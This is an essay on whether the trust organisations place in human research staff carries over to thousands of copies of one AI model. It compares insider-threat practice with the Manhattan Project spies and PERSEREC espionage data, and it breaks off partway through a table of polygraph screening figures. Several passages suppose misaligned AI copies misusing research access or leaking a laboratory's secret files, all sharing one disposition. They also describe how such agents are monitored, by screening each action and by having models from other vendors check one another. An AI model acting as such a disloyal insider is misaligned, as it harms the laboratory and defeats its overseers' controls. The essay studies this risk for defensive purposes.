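# Why trust in human research staff may not carry over to copies of an AI model

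## What an organisation assumes when it trusts its researchers

Personnel security covers whom an organisation hires, what it lets them see, and how it notices when one of them turns against it. Governments and companies developed it for human staff. AI laboratories now give a growing share of their research to AI models, along with some of the access to code, data and computers that an employee would get, and it is far from clear how much of the old practice carries over. A laboratory that hires a thousand researchers makes a thousand separate judgements about whom to trust. The researchers have different upbringings, debts, friends and grudges, so a few misjudgements don't invalidate the rest. If the laboratory instead starts a thousand copies of one AI model, it may be making only one judgement, and a mistake in it could affect all thousand jobs.

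An insider is anyone or anything that could use its authorised access to harm the organisation. Nearly every employee fits this description, but most never do any harm. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) use the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they observe that the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Paul Martin used to head the British government body that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer works on AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They complain that personnel security specialists mostly aren't thinking about AI and that AI specialists mostly aren't thinking about insiders.

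### Weights, copies and dispositions

The AI models that laboratories use for research are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, some of which a computer can run as commands. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. They stay the same until the developer trains the model again. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. If a laboratory starts a thousand copies, they all use the same weights but work from different text. For example, one copy may be working from a bug report and another from a folder of experimental results. A copy that works through a series of steps with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, is usually called an agent.

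A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, even if those situations have not yet arisen. A wine glass is fragile even while it is in the cupboard. A model's dispositions depend on its weights, which all its copies share, so a disposition that one copy has is probably there in the other 999, even if only one of them ever receives the text that brings it out. A model is misaligned if it has aims or tendencies that its developer did not intend.

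Calling a misaligned copy "disloyal" stretches a word meant for people. Martin and Mercer themselves caution that misleading output can be a by-product of statistical prediction, with no intention to deceive. But if a copy leaks a laboratory's secret files, the files are exposed whether or not the copy had a motive, so a disposition to leak is worth knowing about either way.

Laboratories run many copies mainly because it is fast. Splitting a task among dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents can get substantially more done in a given time, at least up to a point, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Its example is 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller case, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published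 in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on one AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings through a common forum. After a combined 800 hours of work, a little under 90 hours each, they had closed 97% of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour. This was one task, and The Next Web calls the evidence on research ability preliminary, but such results give laboratories a reason to run more copies.

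AI agents already do a large amount of research work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that August. These agents may not all have shared one set of weights, because a company can run several models at once. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

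Most of these copies still work more as assistants than as researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. METR found that human researchers remain in control and get much of their acceleration from using models as assistants, though it also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon. Trust already matters, because even an assistant is an insider if it has access to the code.

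### How personnel security works

Martin and Mercer define trust as an intention to make oneself vulnerable to somebody because one has positive expectations of them. The other party is trustworthy if they have the qualities that would justify this trust. Personnel security exists to keep trust in line with trustworthiness. Martin and Mercer adopt a widely accepted model in which those qualities are good intentions towards the organisation, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three translate reasonably well to AI systems. They find good intentions less clear-cut, which is a problem because spies lack good intentions towards the organisation.

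They divide the protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, usually called vetting, take place before the organisation gives anyone access. The employer verifies the applicant's identity, checks for a criminal record, confirms the education and jobs on the application, and may also ask about large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or ties to hostile groups. In government work, vetting can end in a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see secret information.

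In-trust measures apply once a person has joined. They include confidential channels through which colleagues and managers can raise concerns, and software that looks for unusual behaviour or for data leaving the organisation. An organisation that vetted everyone perfectly would still need them, because most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining rather than arriving with hostile plans. Access also tends to accumulate, because employees change roles and keep their old permissions, which security people call privilege creep. Someone who turns after ten years can therefore do more damage than a new recruit.

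The foundations are what the rest depends on, such as governance and workplace culture. For example, a reporting channel is of little use if staff are afraid to use it.

Martin and Mercer offer analogies for the usual pre-trust checks, since none of them maps directly onto an AI system. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. Where a developer built and trained the model is a little like an applicant's nationality, and its training data is the nearest equivalent to an applicant's associates. AI systems have no criminal records at present, though a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could conceivably keep them. They think the in-trust measures carry over more easily, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed extending company insider programmes to AI.

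Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected, and write that many of its customs have only limited evidence behind them. Practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that a person is about to turn against their organisation. So if a method does badly on copies of an AI model, it should be compared with how well it does on people, which may also be poor.

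### Five assumptions

All of this takes several things for granted, mostly without anyone's spelling them out.

An organisation that trusts its researchers assumes that disloyalty is rare. When it screens applicants, it expects nearly all of them to be honest and tries to find the exceptions. The share of a population that has a trait is called the trait's base rate, and a low base rate of disloyalty makes the risk of giving most staff wide access acceptable. The rate among human researchers is hard to estimate because capable insiders hide what they do. Martin and Mercer think organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they mistake a lack of detected cases for a lack of cases.

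One person's disloyalty is only weak evidence that another person is disloyal. When investigators find a spy in a department, they look closely at the spy's friends and contacts, but they don't conclude that the whole department works for the enemy. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had several spies on its staff, but its managers would have been wrong to infer much from this about the loyalty of the thousands of others who worked there.

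A person's past predicts their conduct, which is why vetting consists largely of checking records. But the link is weaker than the effort spent on these checks suggests. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, go with a slightly higher risk, and the many insiders who turned against their organisation after joining may have had nothing in their past to find.

An organisation that trusts its researchers assumes that colleagues will notice and report signs of disloyalty, such as unexplained money, odd hours or an interest in other people's projects. This protects the organisation only if those colleagues are observant and loyal. If disloyalty is rare, and one person's disloyalty doesn't make another's more likely, a disloyal researcher's colleagues will nearly always be loyal.

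The threat of punishment deters scientists from selling secrets, because they could lose their careers and their freedom. According to Martin and Mercer, deterrence also discourages bad actors from applying at all, and it depends on making would-be insiders feel likely to be caught.

### What copies put in doubt

Using copies of an AI model most weakens the assumption that researchers' loyalties are independent of one another. A human researcher's loyalty depends on their own life history, whereas copies of a model get their dispositions from the same weights. If one copy tends to misuse its access in some situation, the sensible first guess is that they all do. *What's worse, spies or schemers?*, a blog post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, contrasts a few disloyal employees with copies that may all be disloyal.

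It is only a first guess, because much depends on whether the trouble comes from training or from text the system reads later. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI system, like an employee, may arrive with a harmful propensity or acquire one later. Later causes include new data, well-meaning developers who keep altering the system's instructions, and hostile text from an attacker. Trouble from training is in the weights, and therefore in every copy. Trouble from text may stay with the copy that received it, and that copy then looks much more like a lone disaffected employee. The distinction is blurry, though, because a text that subverts one copy would probably subvert others, whereas a blackmailer who discovers one scientist's gambling debts can't use them against a colleague.

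When disloyalty is rare among human staff, most colleagues are sound on any given day. With copies of an AI model, rarity has to be measured across models rather than workers. The rate affects how likely a laboratory is to pick a bad model, while the number of copies that go bad together depends on how correlated they are. Nobody has a trustworthy base rate for models. Security services have decades of human cases, although the record is patchy, while AI developers have a few years of models, each different from the last.

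The assumption about the past holds up better for copies than one might expect. A single copy has no history worth checking, but whatever other copies of the same model have done is evidence about it. A model in wide use can build up a longer record in a week than any job applicant has. Martin and Mercer add that language models suit testing well, because testers can run many automated tests very quickly and the model never loses patience. In this respect copies are easier to vet than people, because one careful examination bears on every copy. The record is a weaker guide to situations the model has not yet faced. A long record of honest help with ordinary programming is weak evidence of what the same model would do with access to the safeguards on its own successor. The record also becomes out of date when the developer retrains the model, and Martin and Mercer warn of risks that develop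 when an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original did.

The scrutiny of colleagues is harder to replace. An organisation can easily have one copy of a model check another's work, but the checker may share the disposition it is meant to catch. Even without bad intent, it may miss mistakes it would have made itself. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another's output, which they compare to using human colleagues as detectors. This helps to the extent that the models differ, but models from different vendors may still be similar.

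Software can make up for some of this, and here copies again have an advantage over people. Soni reports that every action by Anthropic's agents is screened before it happens. In August 2026, the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. No employer could screen everything its human staff do, and few employees would accept it. The blocks don't necessarily show whether the agents are loyal, since a clumsy command can be blocked as easily as a malicious one, and a harmful action that looks like routine work may get through.

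An organisation has very few ways to punish a copy, which has no salary, career or liberty to lose and whose session will end in any case. A developer can retrain or withdraw a misbehaving model, but whether that prospect restrains a copy depends on the copy's dispositions, which are in doubt. Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI accountable in a meaningful sense, and they see no agreement on who should answer for it meanwhile. When they apply deterrence to AI, they aim it at outsiders who might try to insert, recruit or manipulate an AI insider, rather than at the AI itself. Fear of exposure can still deter these people, but it does nothing about misalignment that arose in training without anyone planning it.

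## The Manhattan Project: how staff were cleared and who spied

The Manhattan Project relied on most of these assumptions while hiring very quickly. After the US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942, the workforce grew to tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and labourers at sites across the country. The project's security officers kept the work secret from Germany and Japan, but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union, an ally that might not remain one. Soviet spies worked at several sites, including Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

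The project's leaders never expected to keep every spy out. They were recruiting thousands of people from almost every background, so some potential spies would probably get through no matter how good the checks were. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the programme.

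### How clearance worked

From June 1940, before the Army was involved, the government's uranium committee had to follow regulations modelled on those of the armed services. It had to classify sensitive material, divide information into compartments and obtain a clearance for every employee. The Army kept all of these rules and added many more.

New recruits filled in a questionnaire about their past, gave their fingerprints and signed a form promising to keep quiet about the project. Construction workers signed the form as well as scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum, the American national museum of nuclear history. Investigators then looked into each recruit's background. Contractors also took part in the process. The man responsible for security at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, came from the legal department of the chemical company DuPont. He describes the site's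 background checks and badges in the Nuclear Museum's *Newton Stapleton's Interview*.

Most people went through only the routine clearance. A more thorough check followed if the first one raised concerns or produced too little information. The typical case was a scientist or technician who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from a country under Axis control.

The deeper checks went mainly to people who looked doubtful. Access to information was decided separately and depended on the job. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) explains that scientific staff at Los Alamos could learn about work well outside their own group, while everyone else got only the information their tasks required. A scientist with an unremarkable file could therefore gain broad knowledge of the bomb after fairly light vetting.

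The Army gave the Manhattan Project its own Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC) detachment on 18 December 1943. CIC officers had worked on the project since February. The War Department was about to hand domestic counterintelligence over to regional commands, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted central control. *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016) reports that the detachment started with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents and grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents within about a year. The project's chief of security was John Lansdale, a former Cleveland trial lawyer. His responsibilities included some 400,000 background investigations of potential staff.

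That comes to about 1,300 investigations for each member of the detachment at its full strength. This figure is rough, because civilian staff and other agencies did some of the work and some of the checks predate the detachment. But it suggests that most of the investigations can't have been very thorough.

The agents also watched people who already had clearance. Some agents worked undercover in the project's offices, laboratories and plants. Others followed suspects while posing as electricians, tourists or gamblers, and one agent spent more than two years as a hotel clerk.

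### Where speed came before vetting

Groves weighed the risk of hiring a doubtful person against what that person could contribute to the bomb, because trained scientists were scarce and, as he later wrote, "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves chose in February 1943 to direct Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. He had never belonged to the Communist Party, as far as the project's leaders knew, but he had given money to causes it supported. His wife, brother and sister-in-law had been members. That summer Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party.

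Pash set out three options. Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who might take over from him, or call him to Washington and warn him about the Espionage Act. Although Pash doubted Oppenheimer's loyalty, he preferred the warning because he thought Oppenheimer would want to protect his future, his reputation and the honour he would get if the bomb worked. He also suggested assigning Oppenheimer two bodyguards who would also watch him.

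In July 1943, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what was in his security files. "He is absolutely essential to the project," he wrote. Groves admitted after the war that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He took a risk that seems to have turned out well, since Oppenheimer is not one of the known spies.

Weeks later Oppenheimer himself reported a possible leak. He told Pash that a friend at the University of California was a go-between for employees of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory and the Soviets. An organisation hopes a loyal colleague will report such things, but Oppenheimer refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend was Haakon Chevalier, who taught Romance languages. The university dismissed him, although the National Counterintelligence Center now thinks he probably didn't pass on any secrets.

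Groves had less of a decision to make about Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came over in late 1943 with a team of British scientists, because the Americans accepted Britain's vetting of its own people. That saved time and avoided offending an ally. But Fuchs had been a member of the German Communist Party, and as a refugee from Germany he would have been an obvious candidate for the more thorough check if he had applied to the project directly.

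### What the wartime counts measure

*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives totals from the project's official history. Counterintelligence agents handled over 1,000 general investigations of subversion and over 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.

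Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidents, so these figures don't show how many people were disloyal. An employee who leaked something by accident usually got a reprimand and a warning. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235. Investigators eventually traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and found it to be harmless.

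The sabotage figure is even less informative. Agents investigated every breakdown they couldn't readily explain, so a high count partly reflects how careful they were. The National Counterintelligence Center reports no established case of sabotage by enemy agents during the war. When the first big magnets at the Tennessee uranium plant failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. Someone drove nails through electric cables at another plant on the site, and the evidence suggested that disgruntled employees were responsible.

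Some of the 100 or so espionage cases were real. In early 1943 investigators identified Berkeley employees who were giving information to Communist Party members, who passed it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the employees, and the Army drafted those it could and assigned them to harmless postings where it could watch them. A Berkeley scientist lost his job in 1944 for talking to Soviet officials. The same year the FBI found that a Soviet agent had obtained technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. One of the men dismissed there had already left for a military posting in northern Canada with highly classified material in his baggage.

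Wartime counterintelligence caught spies, and this may have made it overconfident. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page of the official history, written in 1944, which claims that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information. By then, Fuchs had been a Soviet source for more than two years. The total of 100 suspected cases includes suspicions that were never confirmed and omits spies whom nobody suspected, so it isn't even an upper limit on the number of spies.

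### The five known spies

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014), he joined the German Communist Party in 1930, fled to England in 1933 and began work on Britain's atomic research in 1941. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence late that year. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked in its Theoretical Division on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. He gave the Soviets detailed information about the design, partly through a courier called Harry Gold. After the war he went back to Britain and continued to spy occasionally. He was exposed largely through Venona, an American project to decode intercepted Soviet cables, and confessed in January 1950.

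Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard in 1944 at 18 and was the youngest scientist recruited to Los Alamos. A background check can't find much on an 18-year-old, though OSTI describes him as a long-time communist. In October 1944 he walked into the Communist Party's office in New York. He eventually met a writer for a Soviet paper and gave him a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the implosion bomb. Hall said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing when agents questioned him, and the government didn't want to reveal Venona in court. His name became public only when the government released the Venona cables in 1995.

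David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had joined the Young Communist League with his wife Ruth in early 1943, more than a year before the Army sent him to the project through its Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical skills. Either the security check missed his membership or nobody thought it mattered enough to keep him out. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who already ran a ring of engineers spying for the Soviets, recruited him in November 1944. Greenglass helped make moulds for the explosive charges that drove the implosion. He sent Rosenberg a crude sketch of the bomb with twelve pages of notes, and also supplied a piece of the triggering mechanism. He later described himself as "young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist". The FBI traced him through Fuchs and Gold in June 1950.

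George Koval was a trained intelligence officer. He was born in Iowa, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, recruited him there and sent him back to the United States in 1939. The US Army then drafted him, assigned him to the Special Engineer Detachment and in August 1944 posted him to Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, where he worked in radiation safety with a top-secret clearance. A background check should have uncovered his years in the Soviet Union, but investigators evidently missed them or didn't act on them. Koval reported on the plants at Oak Ridge and later, from Dayton, Ohio, on the initiator, a small polonium device inside the implosion bomb. He received an honourable discharge from the Army, sailed for Europe in 1948 and never returned. In 2007 Russia awarded him a posthumous medal and publicly credited him for his part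 in the Soviet bomb.

The fifth spy, Oscar Seborer, was not publicly known until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He was an engineering student from a communist family with several connections to Soviet intelligence. He too came through the Special Engineer Detachment, and he worked at Oak Ridge before arriving at Los Alamos in December 1944. His group worked on the electronics that made the bomb's detonators fire at the same moment. He also belonged to a unit that monitored the first atomic explosion.

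Nobody knows what Seborer handed over. His contact, a lawyer named Isidore Needleman, claimed it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But according to a 1947 KGB message, Soviet intelligence had hardly used Seborer's group. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the GRU may have used him earlier, and note that he received a Soviet medal in 1964. The New York Times suggested in January 2020 that he probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr, a historian at the laboratory, finds no evidence for this and thinks the information Seborer could have seen was about as valuable as what Greenglass saw.

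Later vetting turned up Seborer's communist associations but no hint of spying. A Navy laboratory where he worked after the war recommended removing him as a security risk in August 1949, but a review board overturned the decision within three weeks. He resigned from his next Navy job in 1951, when he was the only man in his unit without a clearance, and left the country a month later. The FBI learned of his spying only in 1955, after he had moved behind the Iron Curtain, because Needleman confided in a fellow communist who was an FBI informant.

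### How rare were they?

The obvious way to estimate a base rate is to divide the number of spies by the number of people employed. The 400,000 background investigations can stand in for the number employed, though that figure is probably too high because some of the people investigated never took a job. For Los Alamos, 2,500 is a reasonable estimate of the civilians and soldiers doing technical work by the end of the war, depending on who counts as technical. Koval never worked there, which leaves four spies at Los Alamos.

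| Spies counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 known spies | 400,000 people investigated | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5 known spies | 100,000 people, if far fewer were employed | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 known spies at Los Alamos | 5,000 staff, on a loose definition | 1 in 1,250 |
| 4 known spies at Los Alamos | 2,500 technical staff | 1 in 625 |
| 4 known spies at Los Alamos | 1,500 staff, on a strict definition | 1 in 375 |

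Spies were 128 times as common among the technical staff of Los Alamos as among everyone employed (80,000 divided by 625). Even the two closest figures in the table, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,250, differ by a factor of 16. The rate depends much more on who is counted than on the exact headcounts.

Counting only five spies is also a bit arbitrary, because it leaves out the employees caught at Berkeley and Chicago and two scientists on the allied project in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May visited the Chicago laboratory several times. Adding ten such people would change the project-wide rate from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 27,000, still far lower than the rate at Los Alamos.

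The Los Alamos figure is more useful for deciding how far to trust the people who design a weapon, because the wider figure includes many construction workers and plant operators who had little worth stealing. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, officials even gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were producing. One of those workers could have been as devoted to Stalin as Fuchs was and never been counted as a spy. Moscow also pressed its officers in America to find sources inside the project, so it makes sense that known spies are most common where the best secrets were. The base rate of spying therefore partly reflects how much opportunity people had to spy.

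These rates count only known spies, and some took decades to identify. Until 1995 the public knew of two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. The Venona release that year revealed Hall, and Seborer became publicly known in 2019, which brought the total to four, double the earlier number, more than 70 years after the war. If historians have found only half of the spies at Los Alamos, the true rate there was about 1 in 310.

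Some spies elsewhere in the project certainly remain unidentified. OSTI mentions a physicist codenamed MAR, who moved to Hanford in October 1943, and a source called QUANTUM, who supplied secrets about uranium enrichment in the summer of 1943. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

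### Did each spy have his own reasons?

OSTI concludes that most of those who helped the Soviets did so out of ideology rather than for money, and there is no sign that any of the five atomic spies was an exception. This doesn't fit well with the view, sometimes taken by people who study insiders, that each person turns disloyal for reasons of their own. Many American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war. The Soviet Union was allied with the United States against Germany, and Soviet recruiters told sympathisers that Washington was delaying victory by withholding information, an argument that could appeal to many people at once.

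Some of the spies also had personal links to one another. Greenglass spied for his brother-in-law. KGB files describe a group of sources, almost certainly the Seborers, that included three brothers and a woman who was probably the wife of one of them. At Berkeley, a leading party member advised another communist to keep his laboratory job because he could learn about secret work there.

Although they shared an ideology, they made their decisions largely separately. Most of the volunteers approached Soviet intelligence themselves, without knowing that anyone else had done so. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew that the other two were spies. They therefore couldn't agree on a story or cover for one another, but the others were also harder to catch once one was found. Fuchs's confession led investigators to Gold and then to Greenglass and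 Rosenberg, but no further. Neither Gold nor the Greenglasses recognised the Seborers in a photograph the FBI showed them.

As far as anyone knows, most sympathisers never spied. Communist ties were therefore some evidence that a person might spy, but fairly weak evidence. A rule against hiring anyone with such ties might have kept out Fuchs, Greenglass and Seborer if investigators had applied it thoroughly. It would also have excluded Oppenheimer and an unknown number of other loyal scientists. Catching Koval would have required a different check, since he had to hide where he had lived rather than what he believed.

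A shared cause made each of a large group of people somewhat more likely to spy, and a small number of them then decided to, mostly on their own. The spies were therefore not "idiosyncratic" if that means they had nothing in common. One worker's untrustworthiness was some evidence, though weak, that another who shared his politics was also untrustworthy. Copies of an AI model have far more in common than a political sympathy, so the wartime pattern is poor evidence that their failures would be as weakly correlated.

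### Why a few spies were enough

On the middle estimate, 99.84% of the technical staff at Los Alamos were never found to be spies, but secrets still reached the Soviet Union. Soviet espionage probably brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months, according to OSTI, and the device the Soviets tested on 29 August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. Unlike most other losses an organisation might suffer, a leak of secrets can take just one disloyal person, even among thousands of loyal staff.

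Groves's main protection against this was compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own work. He called it "the very heart of security". Officials divided up the blueprints for the production plants so that no one could infer much from the part they had. They also spread orders for equipment and raw materials among different suppliers. An agreement of June 1943 specified what information Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could share with each other and named the people who could share it.

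Judging by Carr's account, this limited what some of the spies could learn. Seborer could have learned about detonating circuits and measurement techniques, and something about how the weapon went together, but he would have known nothing about making plutonium or enriching uranium. But there were gaps. Staff at Los Alamos could leave a safe open as long as an authorised person was watching it, and a technician who knew some physics could have worked out the basic idea of implosion from what he saw.

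Many scientists hated compartmentalisation. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that working under the policy was like doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had its bomb material 18 months earlier if people had been free to share information. Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics, and nobody can check his estimate. But if he was roughly right, the policy delayed the Americans by about as much time as espionage saved the Soviets.

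It also did least to restrain Fuchs, the person who mattered most. Some people had to understand how the parts of the bomb fitted together, and he was one of them. He was a senior theorist who attended meetings between the laboratory's divisions and knew something about the work of every major group. Before Los Alamos, he had worked out the theory of the control system for the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium. He therefore knew in detail both how the weapon was designed and how to make material for it, which Carr says was almost unique among the senior researchers.

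## Other human cases: how rare disloyalty was, and when it came in groups

The Manhattan Project lasted only a few years, and we can't learn much about disloyalty in general from its five known spies. PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Defense Department, has spent three decades collecting cases of Americans who spied against their own country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them.

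The Defense Department set up PERSEREC in 1986 because of John Walker, a Navy radio operator who handled codes and had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. Walker had recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Most of the people in the database were not part of a ring like his, but some were, and those cases matter most for the comparison with copies of an AI model.

### How PERSEREC collected its cases

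PERSEREC's researchers built their database mainly from newspapers, magazines, biographies and published case histories. It includes people convicted of spying, attempting to spy or conspiring to spy. It also includes people who defected, killed themselves, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence against them was clear.

About nine in ten of them (186 people) committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means giving a foreign government information that the United States wanted to control. The rest leaked secrets to the press, broke export laws, stole commercial secrets or worked as undeclared foreign agents.

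The number of Americans known to have been involved in espionage keeps rising, partly because old cases come to light. PERSEREC's first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, and a third report in 2008 covered 173. One later addition was Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983 but whose spying did not become public until 2013.

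The count is also too high in one respect, because it includes people who never gave secrets to a foreign buyer. Investigators caught 54 of the 209 before they had passed on anything. Some offenders dealt only with FBI agents posing as foreign buyers. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, left three thumb drives of secrets in a hollow tree for Vladimir, a Russian the FBI had invented. Hoffman was willing to betray his country, but he might never have found a real buyer.

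### What made them do it

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, or just under half. Another 52 put a different country or cause ahead of the United States, 27 acted mainly out of resentment, usually about their jobs, and 19 wanted to please somebody. Only five acted mainly because someone coerced them. The coders inferred these motives from published accounts rather than interviews, and Herbig admits that ranking one motive above another is subjective.

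Money was the main motive for 63% of spies who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties were the main motive for another 35% of that later group. So the wartime spies, who acted mainly out of ideology, weren't typical of those who followed.

PERSEREC knows how 207 of the people in the database started. Of these, 120 (58%) approached a foreign power themselves, while foreign intelligence services recruited 57, friends recruited 22 and relatives recruited eight.

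Many had personal problems when they began. A third reportedly had problems with debt, and a tenth had marital problems within the previous six months. Herbig describes a common sequence in which a problem builds up for months and then a last event, such as another bill from a divorce lawyer, pushes the person into acting. These figures don't show that debt or divorce is a good warning sign, because many loyal employees also have debts and unhappy marriages, and the database includes no loyal employees for comparison. But the figures may help explain why disloyalty is usually scattered, since one employee's divorce doesn't affect a coworker's loyalty.

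Most of these people had already passed vetting. Of the 186 classic spies, 134 held a security clearance when they began to spy and another 10 had held one before, or 77% in total. This fits Martin and Mercer's point that most known insiders turn after joining. However, 77% isn't exactly the share who turned after clearance, because PERSEREC recorded when people began to spy, not when they first thought of it. Some people sought a clearance in order to spy. Chinese intelligence paid Glenn Shriver, a young American living in Shanghai, $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and then the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any secret documents.

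The people around a spy could often see warning signs. At least 44 of the 209 spies displayed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Tips account for between a fifth and a third of the known methods of detection, depending on the period, although not all tips came from colleagues. Herbig also cites research showing that people are reluctant to report one another.

### How rare were they?

Of the 209 people in the database, 138 held a clearance when they started, so the natural comparison is with all clearance holders. About 4.2 million people held a US security clearance or were eligible for one in 2015. The number differed in other decades, so the 4 million used here for the whole period is only a round figure.

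| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All known spies with clearances, against the people cleared at any one time | 138 out of 4 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| The same spies, against everyone cleared at some point from 1947 to 2015 | 138 out of 27.6 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| The same, if nine spies escaped notice for each one found | 1,380 out of 27.6 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| New known spies per year, against the people cleared in that year | 2 out of 4 million | 1 in 2 million per year |

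The first rate overstates how common known cases were because it compares 69 years of spies with a single year's workforce. The second rate corrects for this using a guess that people held a clearance for ten years on average. If the true average was five years, twice as many people held clearances over the period, and the rate would be 1 in 400,000.

Undetected spies are a much bigger problem. Herbig writes that more cases undoubtedly exist, some secret and some that nobody has uncovered. Spies can be easy to miss even when the evidence is public. Klehr and Haynes found the story of Oscar Seborer's atomic espionage in a few dozen pages scattered among tens of thousands that the FBI had released in 2011. The table's ratio of nine undetected spies to one detected spy is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ratio.

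Even the rate of 1 in 20,000 is far below the 1 in 625 for known spies among the technical staff of Los Alamos. Wartime physicists weren't necessarily less loyal than later civil servants, since many people with clearances never see anything a foreign power would pay for. For the 1940s, historians also have notes from Soviet files and decoded Soviet cables, which exposed spies who would otherwise have stayed hidden. Later decades may have had similar spies whom no such source has revealed. The Los Alamos rate may therefore be the better guide for people with access to very valuable secrets, and a laboratory might reasonably worry about one researcher in several hundred, though not about most of them.

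### Why rarity makes screening hard

If spies are so rare, a test that picks them out would be useful. Several US agencies use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists examined whether the US Energy Department should use polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories, including Los Alamos.

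The committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would give a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought real polygraph tests were less accurate than this. Examiners still have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

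| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

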